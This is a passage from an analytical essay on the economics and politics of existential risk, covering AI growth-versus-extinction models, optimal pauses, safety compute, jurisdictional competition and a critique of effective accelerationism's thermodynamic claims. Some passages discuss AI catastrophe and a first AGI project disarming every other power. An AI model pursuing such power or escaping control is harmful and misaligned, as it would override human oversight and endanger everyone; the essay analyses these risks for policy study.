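People may also want growth for its own sake and accept some danger to get it. To estimate how much, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI could raise growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. He valued a year of life for an average American at about six times a year's consumption. The yearly risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. If the risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent, more than the gain, and society should stop at once.

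Even at a risk of 1 per cent, society should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, it should stop after 40 years, by which time consumption would have grown 55-fold and humanity would have run a one in three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

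Jones then considered a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently improves life. He calculated the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, first for growth of 10 per cent a year and then for an immediate jump to infinite consumption. He repeated both calculations assuming that AI would also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

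| *γ* | Fast growth | Fast growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve anyone's life. Longer lives justify much more risk, because they do not lose their value in the same way and because, as Jones observes, ordinary deaths and extinction are "in the same units".

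Without longer lives, giving more weight to the future reduced the acceptable risk for infinite consumption to 3.1 per cent when *γ* was 2. With longer lives, it raised the acceptable risk to 91 per cent, because every later generation would benefit too. But these figures come from comparing using AI now with never using it. If people could wait 50 years and get the same medicine at a much lower risk, future generations would lose very little by the delay.

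Jones acknowledged that he had left out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added both to the model. An error in the original code affected the results on pauses. In the corrected version, released in August 2025, some pause was best in certain cases.

### Lives lost while waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence centers on the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but the untreated disease will, and the patient has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

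His basic formula for the best delay, counting only people now alive, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 per cent and 0.07 per cent. Suppose *p* is 20 per cent. If safety work cuts the risk by a fifth each year, the best delay is about three years, leaving a risk of nearly 10 per cent at launch. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent of its value each year, launching immediately is best, since waiting achieves so little. If it cuts the risk by nine-tenths each year, the best delay is only about 15 months.

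The death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for modelling a short delay. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But death rates rise with age, and the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Using 0.8 per cent in the first example lengthens the best delay from three years to more than eight.

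The answer changes further if all future generations count. The best time to launch then depends on the chance of extinction during the wait, rather than on how many people die of old age. If superintelligence would end a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the same formula gives a delay of 17 years, and people should launch only when the risk from launching has fallen below half a per cent. At today's rate, about a billion people would die during that wait. Bostrom has said that he would not, all things considered, endorse the narrower standpoint of counting only people alive now, though he thinks it deserves some weight.

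He also points out that a real pause might not provide the safety the formula assumes. It could drive research into secret or military programmes, or let better chips accumulate until AI advanced in a sudden jump. It could also become permanent. He is less worried about a leading company using part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up.

### Changing what people work on

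A general acceleration reduces total risk if most of the danger is state risk, technology or wealth will end that risk, and safeguards advance as quickly as everything else. AI may not meet these conditions. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* used Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to argue for speeding up AI, but their main result is about speeding up technology in general. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may protect against pandemics better than speeding up or slowing down all research.

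*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to a single AI company. It models the period in which the company's systems go from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Running a powerful model creates state risk, and training a stronger one creates transition risk, so slowing down helps only if the company uses the extra time for productive safety research.

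Gan uses a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety and then resumes development with the extra chips it has acquired, the risk falls to 8 per cent, with a delay of at most a year. This approach still works if safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than the example implies. If it is much less productive than that, keeping the risk under Gan's monthly limit requires a longer delay.

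The company could also keep its current pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) found that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the risk from 75 per cent to 51 without delaying any advance in capability. With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the same shift cut it to 14. In the first case, customers would lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise have received during the period, and the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend on invented risks and assume that safety research works, but they show that a large reduction in risk need not involve slower progress.

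Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar practical conclusion from the opposite direction. They advise people who care only about survival to support safety measures that are "sufficiently targeted" and do little to slow broad technological progress. They add that their work is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, contrary to the impression Andreessen's writing might give. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it lets people afford strict rules sooner.

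## Economists against global regulation of the future

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a single society choosing how much to spend on safety, but the world has nearly 200 governments. Several libertarian writers think this is fortunate because when governments try different rules, people can compare the results, copy what works and leave places with bad rules. Robin Hanson, who called the long reflection crazy, has warned for years that the world is losing this variety and that plans to manage humanity's future could remove what is left.

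### Many trials, imitation and exit

The legal scholar Ilya Somin made the general case for jurisdictional competition in a Cato Institute essay against world government. Governments compete for investment, trade and skilled workers, which limits how heavily they can tax and regulate. A country that finds a better policy can get ahead, as Britain did in the nineteenth century, and others may copy it. Somin thinks the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe.

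People can also leave a country, which Somin calls voting with their feet, but nobody could emigrate from a world government. A single voter has almost no chance of changing the result of a national election and so has little reason to study the policies on offer, whereas a family that emigrates gets the government it chose and has every reason to find out what that government is like.

Somin worries more about dictatorship. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and freer neighbours made people in the Soviet bloc restless, but a worldwide dictatorship would have no foreign enemies or neighbours. The economist Bryan Caplan made a related point on Econlib in 2005. To last, a totalitarian state needs new leaders who still believe in it, but it must expose potential leaders to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals. A state without rivals could keep them ignorant of those ideas. Caplan therefore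 considered any movement towards world government the great political danger.

To show how the risk builds up, Somin imagined a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and gave the chance over a century as 37 per cent. But 37 per cent is the chance that it stays democratic, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. The chance of dictatorship is 63 per cent, which makes his argument stronger. He added that anyone who applies the precautionary principle to the environment should apply it to politics too.

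### One consensus, many governments

Jurisdictional competition only helps if governments do different things, and Hanson doubts that they do. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), he discussed a book that claims American regulation killed nuclear power and held back aircraft. He asked why, if America gave up a useful technology, no other country seized the advantage. Nuclear power is a special case because it is close to nuclear weapons and needs large projects, but Hanson saw the same pattern elsewhere. By his account, Americans at first treated radio frequencies as property, until Herbert Hoover deliberately broke that system and put the government in charge, and nearly every other country copied the worse arrangement for decades. Many people also expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but it did not.

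Hanson's explanation is that elites all over the world talk to one another until they agree, and regulators then follow. He compared these elites to a band of foragers who gossip about a problem until they reach a consensus that nobody can reject without losing status. Regulators get much less blame for a policy that goes wrong if everyone else adopted it too. As a result, policy varies much more over time than from place to place. Hanson also credited John Nye with the simpler explanation that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, and that cautious regulators elsewhere later adopt those countries' standards.

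Hanson's most dramatic example was covid. Early in 2020, health authorities planned to treat the new virus like earlier ones. Within weeks most of them had switched to lockdowns and masks, and almost none would allow trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Hanson thought the switch was significant because no strong new evidence had appeared. But hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing by March, which was strong evidence, and Sweden was an exception because it avoided a lockdown. Genetically modified crops are a clearer exception to uniform regulation, since American farmers grow them widely and European farmers hardly at all.

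Readers also objected that rules may converge because regulators learn from the same mistakes, as air-crash investigators do. But one of them asked what punishes a government for regulating too much, as a disaster does for regulating too little, and this question supports Hanson. In Somin's account, competition from other countries punishes overregulation, but it can't if all countries overregulate together.

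If governments already copy one another as readily as Hanson observes, a rule on DNA synthesis could spread without a world government, whether it is sensible or foolish. This is awkward for both supporters and opponents of global regulation.

### Colonies, reflection and a concession

A world government would make the convergence compulsory. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicted that one would probably emerge over the coming centuries, and that people would rely on it to restrain economic competition, population growth and changes in values. An independent colony around another star could undo these restraints. Its population might grow rapidly, its values might change, and its industries might outcompete those at home. The government could not supervise it closely, because a message to a colony 25 light years away takes 25 years to arrive.

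Such a government also could not tolerate many exceptions. If a single group escaped and kept expanding, its descendants could eventually outnumber everyone who had obeyed. Hanson calls this the single failure problem, and expects that a government facing it would be tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. Bostrom's reasoning about a black ball is similar, in that control is worth little unless it is complete. But the temptation depends on how much the government is trying to control. A government that existed only to stop engineered pandemics would have less reason to fear a distant colony, since a virus released there would be unlikely to reach Earth.

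Hanson also attacks the long reflection for how much control it would require. He argues that irreversible change is quite ordinary. Many small choices, each of them reversible, push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to a change that nobody could undo without enormous difficulty. For example, most people came to live in cities without anyone deciding that they should, and no one could now send them back to the land. To prevent all such change for centuries, an authority would have to interfere in almost everything. Meanwhile, people would get used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

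Some readers replied that even this would be better than extinction or a future in which competition between edited copies of human minds erodes human values. Hanson, who has written a book about a society of such copies, answered that he would prefer that society to an endless reflection, even if the society had no constraints. He also doubted that a long reflection would produce constraints that improved the society.

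Hanson conceded, however, that stopping all irreversible change would take coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing a few exceptional and localised existential risks, such as nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. Only the stronger kind would deserve to be called world government. Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*, where he guesses that humanity could best reach existential security with the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everybody.

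Given Hanson's concession, an objection to the long reflection is no longer automatically an objection to existential security. The concession doesn't show that governments would control the exceptional risks well, or that the burden would be small. Tracking asteroids needs a few telescopes, while guarding against engineered pandemics might mean inspecting laboratories in every country. Hanson's examples also didn't include AI, which is hard to call localised. His concession might still cover a ban on one kind of AI system, but it would not cover an attempt to stop AI from permanently changing jobs, politics or beliefs, because that would require something much closer to the control he was attacking.

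### Competent government and cultural drift

Hanson later worried that governments might become good at what they do, whereas libertarians usually complain that they are bad at it. He invented futarchy, a system in which people choose a measure of success and betting markets predict which policies would raise it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he admitted that if futarchy works as well as he hopes, governments will take over more of life, perhaps up to a global scale. Weak government may have been a large part of why societies had so much competition, and therefore so much cultural evolution.

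*Beware Competent World Govt* describes the outcome he fears most. Suppose people gave a world futarchy the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It might block every rival very effectively while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. This could happen without any cruelty, and Somin's remedies would not help much, because contented residents would have no wish to rebel or leave.

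Hanson explains the shrinking population with his theory of cultural drift, which he discussed on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and summarised in *Our Big Oops*. He argues that humans prosper because they copy one another's behaviour and natural selection removes the habits that fail. This works only if there are enough different cultures, under enough selection pressure, to keep up with changes in the environment and with each culture's own drift. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. War, famine or disease destroyed those that went wrong, and neighbours replaced them. Since then, nation states have merged them into a few hundred national cultures, which are now dominated by a single global elite, and cultures rarely die.

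Technology and business methods still improve quickly because a firm can try a new method by itself. Norms that depend on everyone else's behaviour are harder to test. Hanson considers falling fertility the clearest sign of trouble, and expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline. In his projection, small, insular and fertile groups such as the Amish, who double every 20 years, then take over. At that rate, they would grow about 33,000-fold in three centuries. This assumes that nothing will change over 15 doublings, which is the kind of extrapolation Masrani criticised in forecasts of famine.

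The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* questions the need for a theory of cultural evolution to say that liberal societies have few children and illiberal ones have many. The theory adds that other shared norms may also be failing, such as those behind spending on medicine and education. But Hanson finds this claim most plausible for fertility, and it is much harder to tell whether the other norms reduce a culture's chances of survival or are merely ones he dislikes.

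He also admits that he has no attractive remedy. Splitting the world into many insular cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would be dreadful. He passes over the fact that the old system also relied on other peasant cultures surviving to take the land of those that collapsed. Selection between cultures armed with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses might leave no neighbours to replace the losers.

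### Two replies to the vulnerable world

Soon after Bostrom's paper appeared, Hanson answered it in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He complained that Bostrom had looked harder for undiscovered benefits of stronger government than for its undiscovered dangers. He also doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, because he had seen no data showing such a trend. The researcher Anders Sandberg had looked for one and found nothing strong. By one index of lethality per dollar, an assault rifle and a nuclear bomb were about equal. Hanson also applied the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" to policies designed around extreme scenarios. The warning is sensible for vague scenarios, but the history of guns and bombs is a poor guide to a weapon that copies itself.

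In a longer reply, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls. He supposes that every dangerous technology has an antidote somewhere in the urn, as a virus has a vaccine. If so, it helps to have many people drawing at once. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before its antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together 9 per cent of the time, and the black ball comes out before its antidote about 45 per cent of the time. Faster drawing also shortens the wait for an antidote that comes later.

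One reader objected that discovering an antidote does not make anyone safe, because a terrorist needs to use a virus only once, while health services have to make a vaccine and get it to people everywhere. Tabarrok answered that relative cost is what matters, and that an antidote should mean a technology cheap and powerful enough to cancel the danger if both appear together. Under that definition, the reader's example no longer counts against Tabarrok, but every black ball is much less likely to have an antidote.

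Tabarrok's own figures don't show that rapid invention is safe. He guessed that humanity had made up to a billion inventions and discoveries. For humanity's survival so far to be more likely than not, each batch of 100,000 must have had at least a 99.993 per cent chance of being harmless. If people in 2200 made 3 billion inventions a year at that level of safety, they would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving one year. Inventions may be far safer than this minimum, but past survival can't show that they are.

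The second half of Tabarrok's reply, about Bostrom's remedy, is better. He argues that a state strong enough to prevent every dangerous invention would first have to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, block harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. Giving it the power to solve a problem would not make it do so. Governments can already abolish wasteful farm subsidies, but nearly all keep paying them because a small, well-organised group benefits. Readers complained that Tabarrok had overstated Bostrom's support for such a state, and he conceded that some of his wording was sloppy. His argument still stands, since he claims that such a state would probably fail even if judged only on whether it reduced catastrophic risk.

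He also thinks narrower rules can misfire. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, may mostly hold back companies that want cheap reactor fuel, because North Korea would ignore it. But he allows that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could bring some easy gains, and cites the agreements and monitoring that have restrained nuclear weapons.

### What competition might choose

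Hanson and Tabarrok both treat competition as a safeguard. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks where competition would lead if nobody could restrain it. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land, so farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers and usually won fights over territory, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. People whose neighbours farmed could not have remained foragers for long, even if they had wanted to.

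If digital minds do most of the work in the future and can copy and edit themselves, the most productive versions will multiply, no matter what they lose in becoming more productive. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Space settlers who use all their resources to spread further could likewise crowd out those who use some of theirs to enjoy life.

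Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. States could coordinate without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. If all three fail, an evolutionary future is hard to avoid. For example, if there is a 60 per cent chance that no lasting world government forms, a 50 per cent chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence is not strong enough either, the chance of an evolutionary future is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Assadi argues that someone must be very confident in at least one of the three to dismiss the danger, but does not defend any particular figures.

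Assadi and Hanson agree about the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Assadi cites Hanson's post on regulators as evidence that competition is currently weak, since countries can restrict nuclear power more heavily than coal without suffering much. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson accepts that a shared elite culture lets the world make some decisions together, but objects that a world which decides as one unit will decay and that others will replace it. Their underlying disagreement is about values. Hanson thinks a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything it cared about. But a lineage that gives up all its ancestors' values to survive doesn't achieve much for those ancestors either.

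Assadi does not call for a world government. An evolutionary future might turn out well, and attempts to prevent one might fail or create other serious risks. Assadi also distinguishes competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections or markets, from competition that nobody can stop. Governments could therefore agree on limits and keep competing within them.

### When one failure reaches everyone

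The right place for those limits depends on how far a failure can spread. Suppose ten jurisdictions each try a different way of approving medicines, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a large improvement. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and the others can then copy it. A bad rule hurts the people of one jurisdiction, who can see better results elsewhere. A single worldwide rule would have only a 10 per cent chance of success, and there would be no other rule in use to compare it with.

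Now suppose that each of the ten permits experiments with a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 per cent.

Imitation does not help here, because the failure harms the jurisdictions that would have learned from it, and neither does exit, because people cannot escape a pandemic by emigrating. If nine jurisdictions forbid the experiments and a tenth allows them, everyone still bears the 1 per cent risk.

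The total risk depends on whether the individual risks are independent. If laboratories might leak a virus, each new laboratory adds to the danger. But if physicists are 99 per cent sure that a kind of experiment is harmless, and their doubt is about a law of nature, then ten such experiments are either all safe or all unsafe. The joint risk stays at 1 per cent, and stopping nine of the ten would not reduce it.

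Competition can also make each government less careful. Suppose that each of ten jurisdictions would gain 3 units from hosting dangerous laboratories, but that each host's laboratories would impose an expected loss of 1 unit on every jurisdiction, including the host. Each jurisdiction is then 2 units better off if it hosts them, whatever the others do. But if all ten do so, each gains 3 units and loses 10, which leaves it 7 units worse off than if none had.

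Somin thinks a few major powers can solve such problems by agreement. America, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gases, and each is so large that it knows the deal will collapse if it cheats. This works when harm depends on a total, as with emissions or ozone-damaging chemicals. It works less well when harm depends on whoever is least careful, because a small country outside the agreement can cause as much damage as a large one.

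The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thinks advanced AI is a danger of this second kind. According to MIRI (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. If the claim is right, letting countries experiment would be disastrous. But it concerns only superhuman systems and gives no reason for a worldwide rule about AI that reads X-rays. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more later. People do know more seven years later, and a treaty that has to cover nearly every country may take years to negotiate.

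The arithmetic supports an agreement that limits how much risk of a named global catastrophe each jurisdiction may create, but lets each decide how to stay within the limit. If all ten jurisdictions cut their risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the joint risk falls from 9.6 per cent to about 1 per cent. If only five do, it is still 5.4 per cent, so wide membership matters. One jurisdiction might rely on licences, another on compulsory insurance and a third on better-sealed laboratories, and each could learn from what the others' methods cost. Since nobody can measure a risk of 0.1 per cent directly, the agreement would in practice have to specify some precautions, which would reduce the variety. If nobody knew how to do the work within the limit, the limit would amount to a ban until somebody found a way.

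The same arithmetic does not support common global rules for medicines or ordinary software, whose failures are mostly local, or a world authority with general powers. Such an authority would also carry the risk of global dictatorship that Somin describes.

Without any agreement, though, a race between countries to build artificial general intelligence might itself end jurisdictional competition. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to succeed could become a world government by accident. If its systems improved themselves fast enough, the project might be able to disarm every other power and stop anyone else from catching up. The note argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies over a single country or company. The coalition's members would hold fixed shares of the vote and offer benefits and credible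 guarantees to the countries left out. They would also agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

Forethought presents these as tentative suggestions that other considerations could outweigh. Dynamists should like the time limit best, but it would protect the members only if they could still enforce it against a project that had become more powerful than all of them.

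## Effective accelerationism and its argument from thermodynamics

Fear of a single project that nobody could check also helped to create effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In a Twitter discussion in early 2023, transcribed as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), the pseudonymous co-founder bayeslord named Bostrom's vulnerable world paper as one of the movement's spurs. Bayeslord thought that worldwide surveillance and predictive policing had become more plausible after covid, and did not want to live under them. E/acc's founders go well beyond defending competition, claiming that physics favours growth and that people should promote it.

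### The founders and what they have done

Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos until Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. By his account, he, bayeslord and a few others discussed the meaning of life on Twitter. Bayeslord remembered talks at three or four in the morning among five to 20 people. They bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In May 2022 they announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that parodied effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, their supporters soon included Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

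The founders took the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence from Nick Land, the British philosopher who popularised accelerationism. Land's writing is bleak about what this intelligence will do to humanity, whereas e/acc is cheerful. Verdon also uses Land's word "hyperstition" for an idea that helps to make itself true. On the podcast Manifold in July 2026, he said that people obsessed with AI doom make it more likely, just as people obsessed with bioweapons may explore dangerous viruses and then let one leak. The worry about viruses is reasonable, but it supports restricting dangerous experiments rather than ignoring the danger.

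Verdon now runs Extropic, which wants to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics and had raised $14.1 million by December 2023, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). In the 2026 interview he praised the American government's AI policy and urged people to contribute to open-source AI, so that no company or country gets far ahead. The founders do not oppose all safety work. Bayeslord called reliability engineering valuable and was tired of reading that e/acc did not want anyone to work on alignment.

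### The argument in six steps

Verdon set out the theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (beff, 2022). The post is a loose list of points, but its main argument is as follows.

1. Matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has done this. Verdon calls the process dissipative adaptation.
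2. Life and evolution are special cases of it, because things that copy themselves use up free energy faster.
3. Intelligence is a quicker version of the same process, since it finds patterns that help an organism to gain resources.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so it is a form of intelligence too.
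5. Adaptation depends on variety. Central control suppresses variety, so a controlled society eventually falls behind an adaptive one.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

A reader can accept any of these steps and still reject the next, and only the last one tells anybody what to do.

### What the Crooks relation compares

Verdon derives the first step from what he calls the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". The name conflates the fluctuation relations of Jarzynski and Crooks with the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. The relations are exact even when a system is far from equilibrium, whereas the theorem, as *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) points out, holds only approximately, for small disturbances.

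Verdon needs the exact kind. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, illustrated it with a gas in a cylinder whose walls keep it in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature. A piston moves in at a steady speed and compresses the gas. In the reversed process, the piston moves out at the same speed. Because the molecules move at random, each run produces a slightly different amount of entropy, *ω*. The Crooks relation is

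P_forward(+*ω*) ÷ P_reverse(−*ω*) = e^*ω*.

The top line is the chance that the compression produces *ω* units of entropy, and the bottom line is the chance that the expansion destroys the same amount. If *ω* is 10, the first is about 22,000 times as likely as the second. For anything big enough to see, such as an egg being scrambled, *ω* is so large that nobody ever observes the reversal.

The relation compares a process with its own reversal, but Verdon's claim compares two different futures. Suppose some atoms in arrangement A could move to arrangement B or to arrangement C. For a system that nothing outside is driving, the same physics gives

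P(A→B) ÷ P(A→C) = [P(B→A) ÷ P(C→A)] × e^(*s*_B − *s*_C),

where *s*_B and *s*_C are the amounts of entropy released into the surroundings on the way. The exponential term favours the future that releases more, as Verdon says. But the chances of going back also matter, and they can outweigh it. If B releases 10 units and C only 5, the exponential term favours B by a factor of 148. If the return from C is 10,000 times as likely as the return from B, however, C is still the likelier future, by a factor of 67.

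Burning a library book, for example, would produce far more entropy than letting it turn yellow, but without a spark the book can sit on its shelf for centuries. How fast something happens depends on the obstacles in its way as well as the energy it would release, so there is no law that matter always takes the path of greatest dissipation.

Jeremy England, the physicist Verdon cites, used the phrase "dissipative adaptation" for a narrower idea. When an outside source such as light keeps supplying energy to matter, an arrangement that absorbs the energy well can cross energy barriers into new arrangements. It then gives off the energy as heat, which makes it unlikely to change back. Over time the matter may come to look well suited to its energy source. This can happen under some conditions and may have played a part in the origin of life, but it doesn't establish a law about companies and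 states.

### A bacterium and its reversal

England's best-known result concerns things that copy themselves. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, reasoned that one bacterium easily becomes two, while two bacteria practically never become one plus a pile of food. Since heat and irreversibility go together, this difference should set a minimum on the heat that a dividing cell gives off. If *g* is the rate at which something copies itself and *δ* is the rate at which a copy reverts to its original ingredients, then

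heat ÷ temperature + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(*g* ÷ *δ*).

The left-hand side is the total entropy that one replication produces. Something that copies itself 1,000 times as fast as it reverts must produce at least ln(1,000), or about 7, units of entropy per replication.

To apply this to the bacterium *E. coli*, England needed the chance that a cell would turn back into food during the 20 minutes it takes to divide. Nobody can calculate that directly, so he used an event he was confident was more likely, the spontaneous breaking of every peptide bond holding the cell's proteins together. A bacterium has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts around 600 years in water. The resulting minimum was about 42 units of heat per bond, before allowing for entropy changes inside the system. Real bacteria give off about 220, a little over five times as much. The preprint, *Statistical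 Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), had put the minimum at 75, so the answer depends a good deal on how one models the disintegration.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepted England's general framework but rejected the usual interpretation of the bound. Bacteria never die from all their peptide bonds breaking at once. About one in 2,000 dies per generation, and using that death rate in the formula gives a minimum dissipation of only 7.6 units for the whole cell. That is less than the cell gets from a single molecule of its chemical fuel and over 40 billion times less than it actually dissipates, so the bound gives biologists almost no information.

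Kolchinsky also proved that nothing can both copy itself and revert to its original ingredients at constant rates per individual. If copies reverted that readily on their own, the ingredients would also combine readily on their own, and most new copies would form that way instead of being made by existing ones. Real organisms decay into different waste products, and no universal law connects the speed of that decay with the speed or heat of replication.

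### No preferred speed and no guaranteed survivors

Even on England's own interpretation, the physics gives e/acc limited support. He wrote that, of two equally durable and equally organised replicators, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. This is the closest his paper comes to Verdon's view, but it concerns the highest possible growth rate, not the rate that evolution will produce. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reports that *E. coli* could grow much faster without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. England thought it unlikely to evolve that way, because a cell has to do many things besides divide.

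The bound also depends only on the ratio of the copying rate to the decay rate. Suppose that each individual of one kind makes 2 copies an hour and has a decay rate of 1 an hour, while each of another kind makes 200 copies an hour and has a decay rate of 100. The second population grows a hundred times as fast, yet the minimum entropy per copy is the same for both, about 0.7 units. Thermodynamics therefore gives no basis for deciding whether AI should advance at its current pace or at half that pace.

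Thermodynamics also does not always favour what is complex or lasting. England calculated that the central reaction of a certain self-copying RNA molecule must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. In DNA, which is far more durable, the same reaction at the same speed would have to release 16, so it could not happen. He concluded that simpler construction and parts that wear out sooner can be a winning strategy among similar competitors. Verdon's "greater and smarter civilizations" may well win too, but they would need a different advantage from the one England described.

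England also noted that the bacteria in his imaginary experiment, which grow on the energy stored in their broth, eventually overgrow the container, starve and fall apart. Unlike a sealed flask, the Earth keeps receiving sunlight, but the equations don't guarantee that any particular species will keep using it. Verdon would agree that they don't guarantee human survival, since he calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to move into machines. He is more confident about consciousness, and wrote that nobody needs to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence because it would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. But neither Crooks' relation nor England's bound includes consciousness. Whether consciousness helps a mind compete is an open question, and the physics is just as compatible with Assadi's extreme case, in which digital minds stop being conscious because it doesn't help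 them compete.

### Fisher's theorem and the good and bad tails

Verdon supports the claim about variety with a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. In Verdon's version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how widely its members differ. Fisher's actual theorem, from 1930, is narrower. It equates the rate at which natural selection raises average fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. It covers only the change due to selection, so average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse or rivals get better.

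Both conditions matter when the theorem is applied to markets. Suppose firms that grow by 10 per cent a year make up half of an economy, and firms that grow by 30 per cent make up the other half. Average growth is 20 per cent. A year later the faster firms make up more of the economy, so average growth rises to 20.8 per cent. If half the economy instead shrank by 10 per cent and the other half grew by 50 per cent, average growth would again start at 20 per cent but would rise to 27.5 per cent. Tripling the gap between the growth rates makes the improvement nine times as large, as Verdon would hope.

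But this works only if the firms that did well keep doing well. If their growth was luck, next year's average will be 20 per cent again, however large the differences were. Real firms grow through both lasting advantages and luck. They can keep a good method, and rivals can copy it much faster than genes spread, but a firm may also grow because its competitor's factory burned down. "Fitness" here also means growth, not benefit to the public, so a company that sells virus-making equipment to anyone who asks might be very fit.

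The theorem is about competition among many members of a population, and a catastrophe that reaches everyone leaves no population to improve. The physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts Manifold, raised the natural reply with Verdon on the show, which is that safety advocates would take as much variance as they could get if they could keep the risk of a disaster for humans as low as possible. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because disruptive innovations come from the same rare, extreme events.

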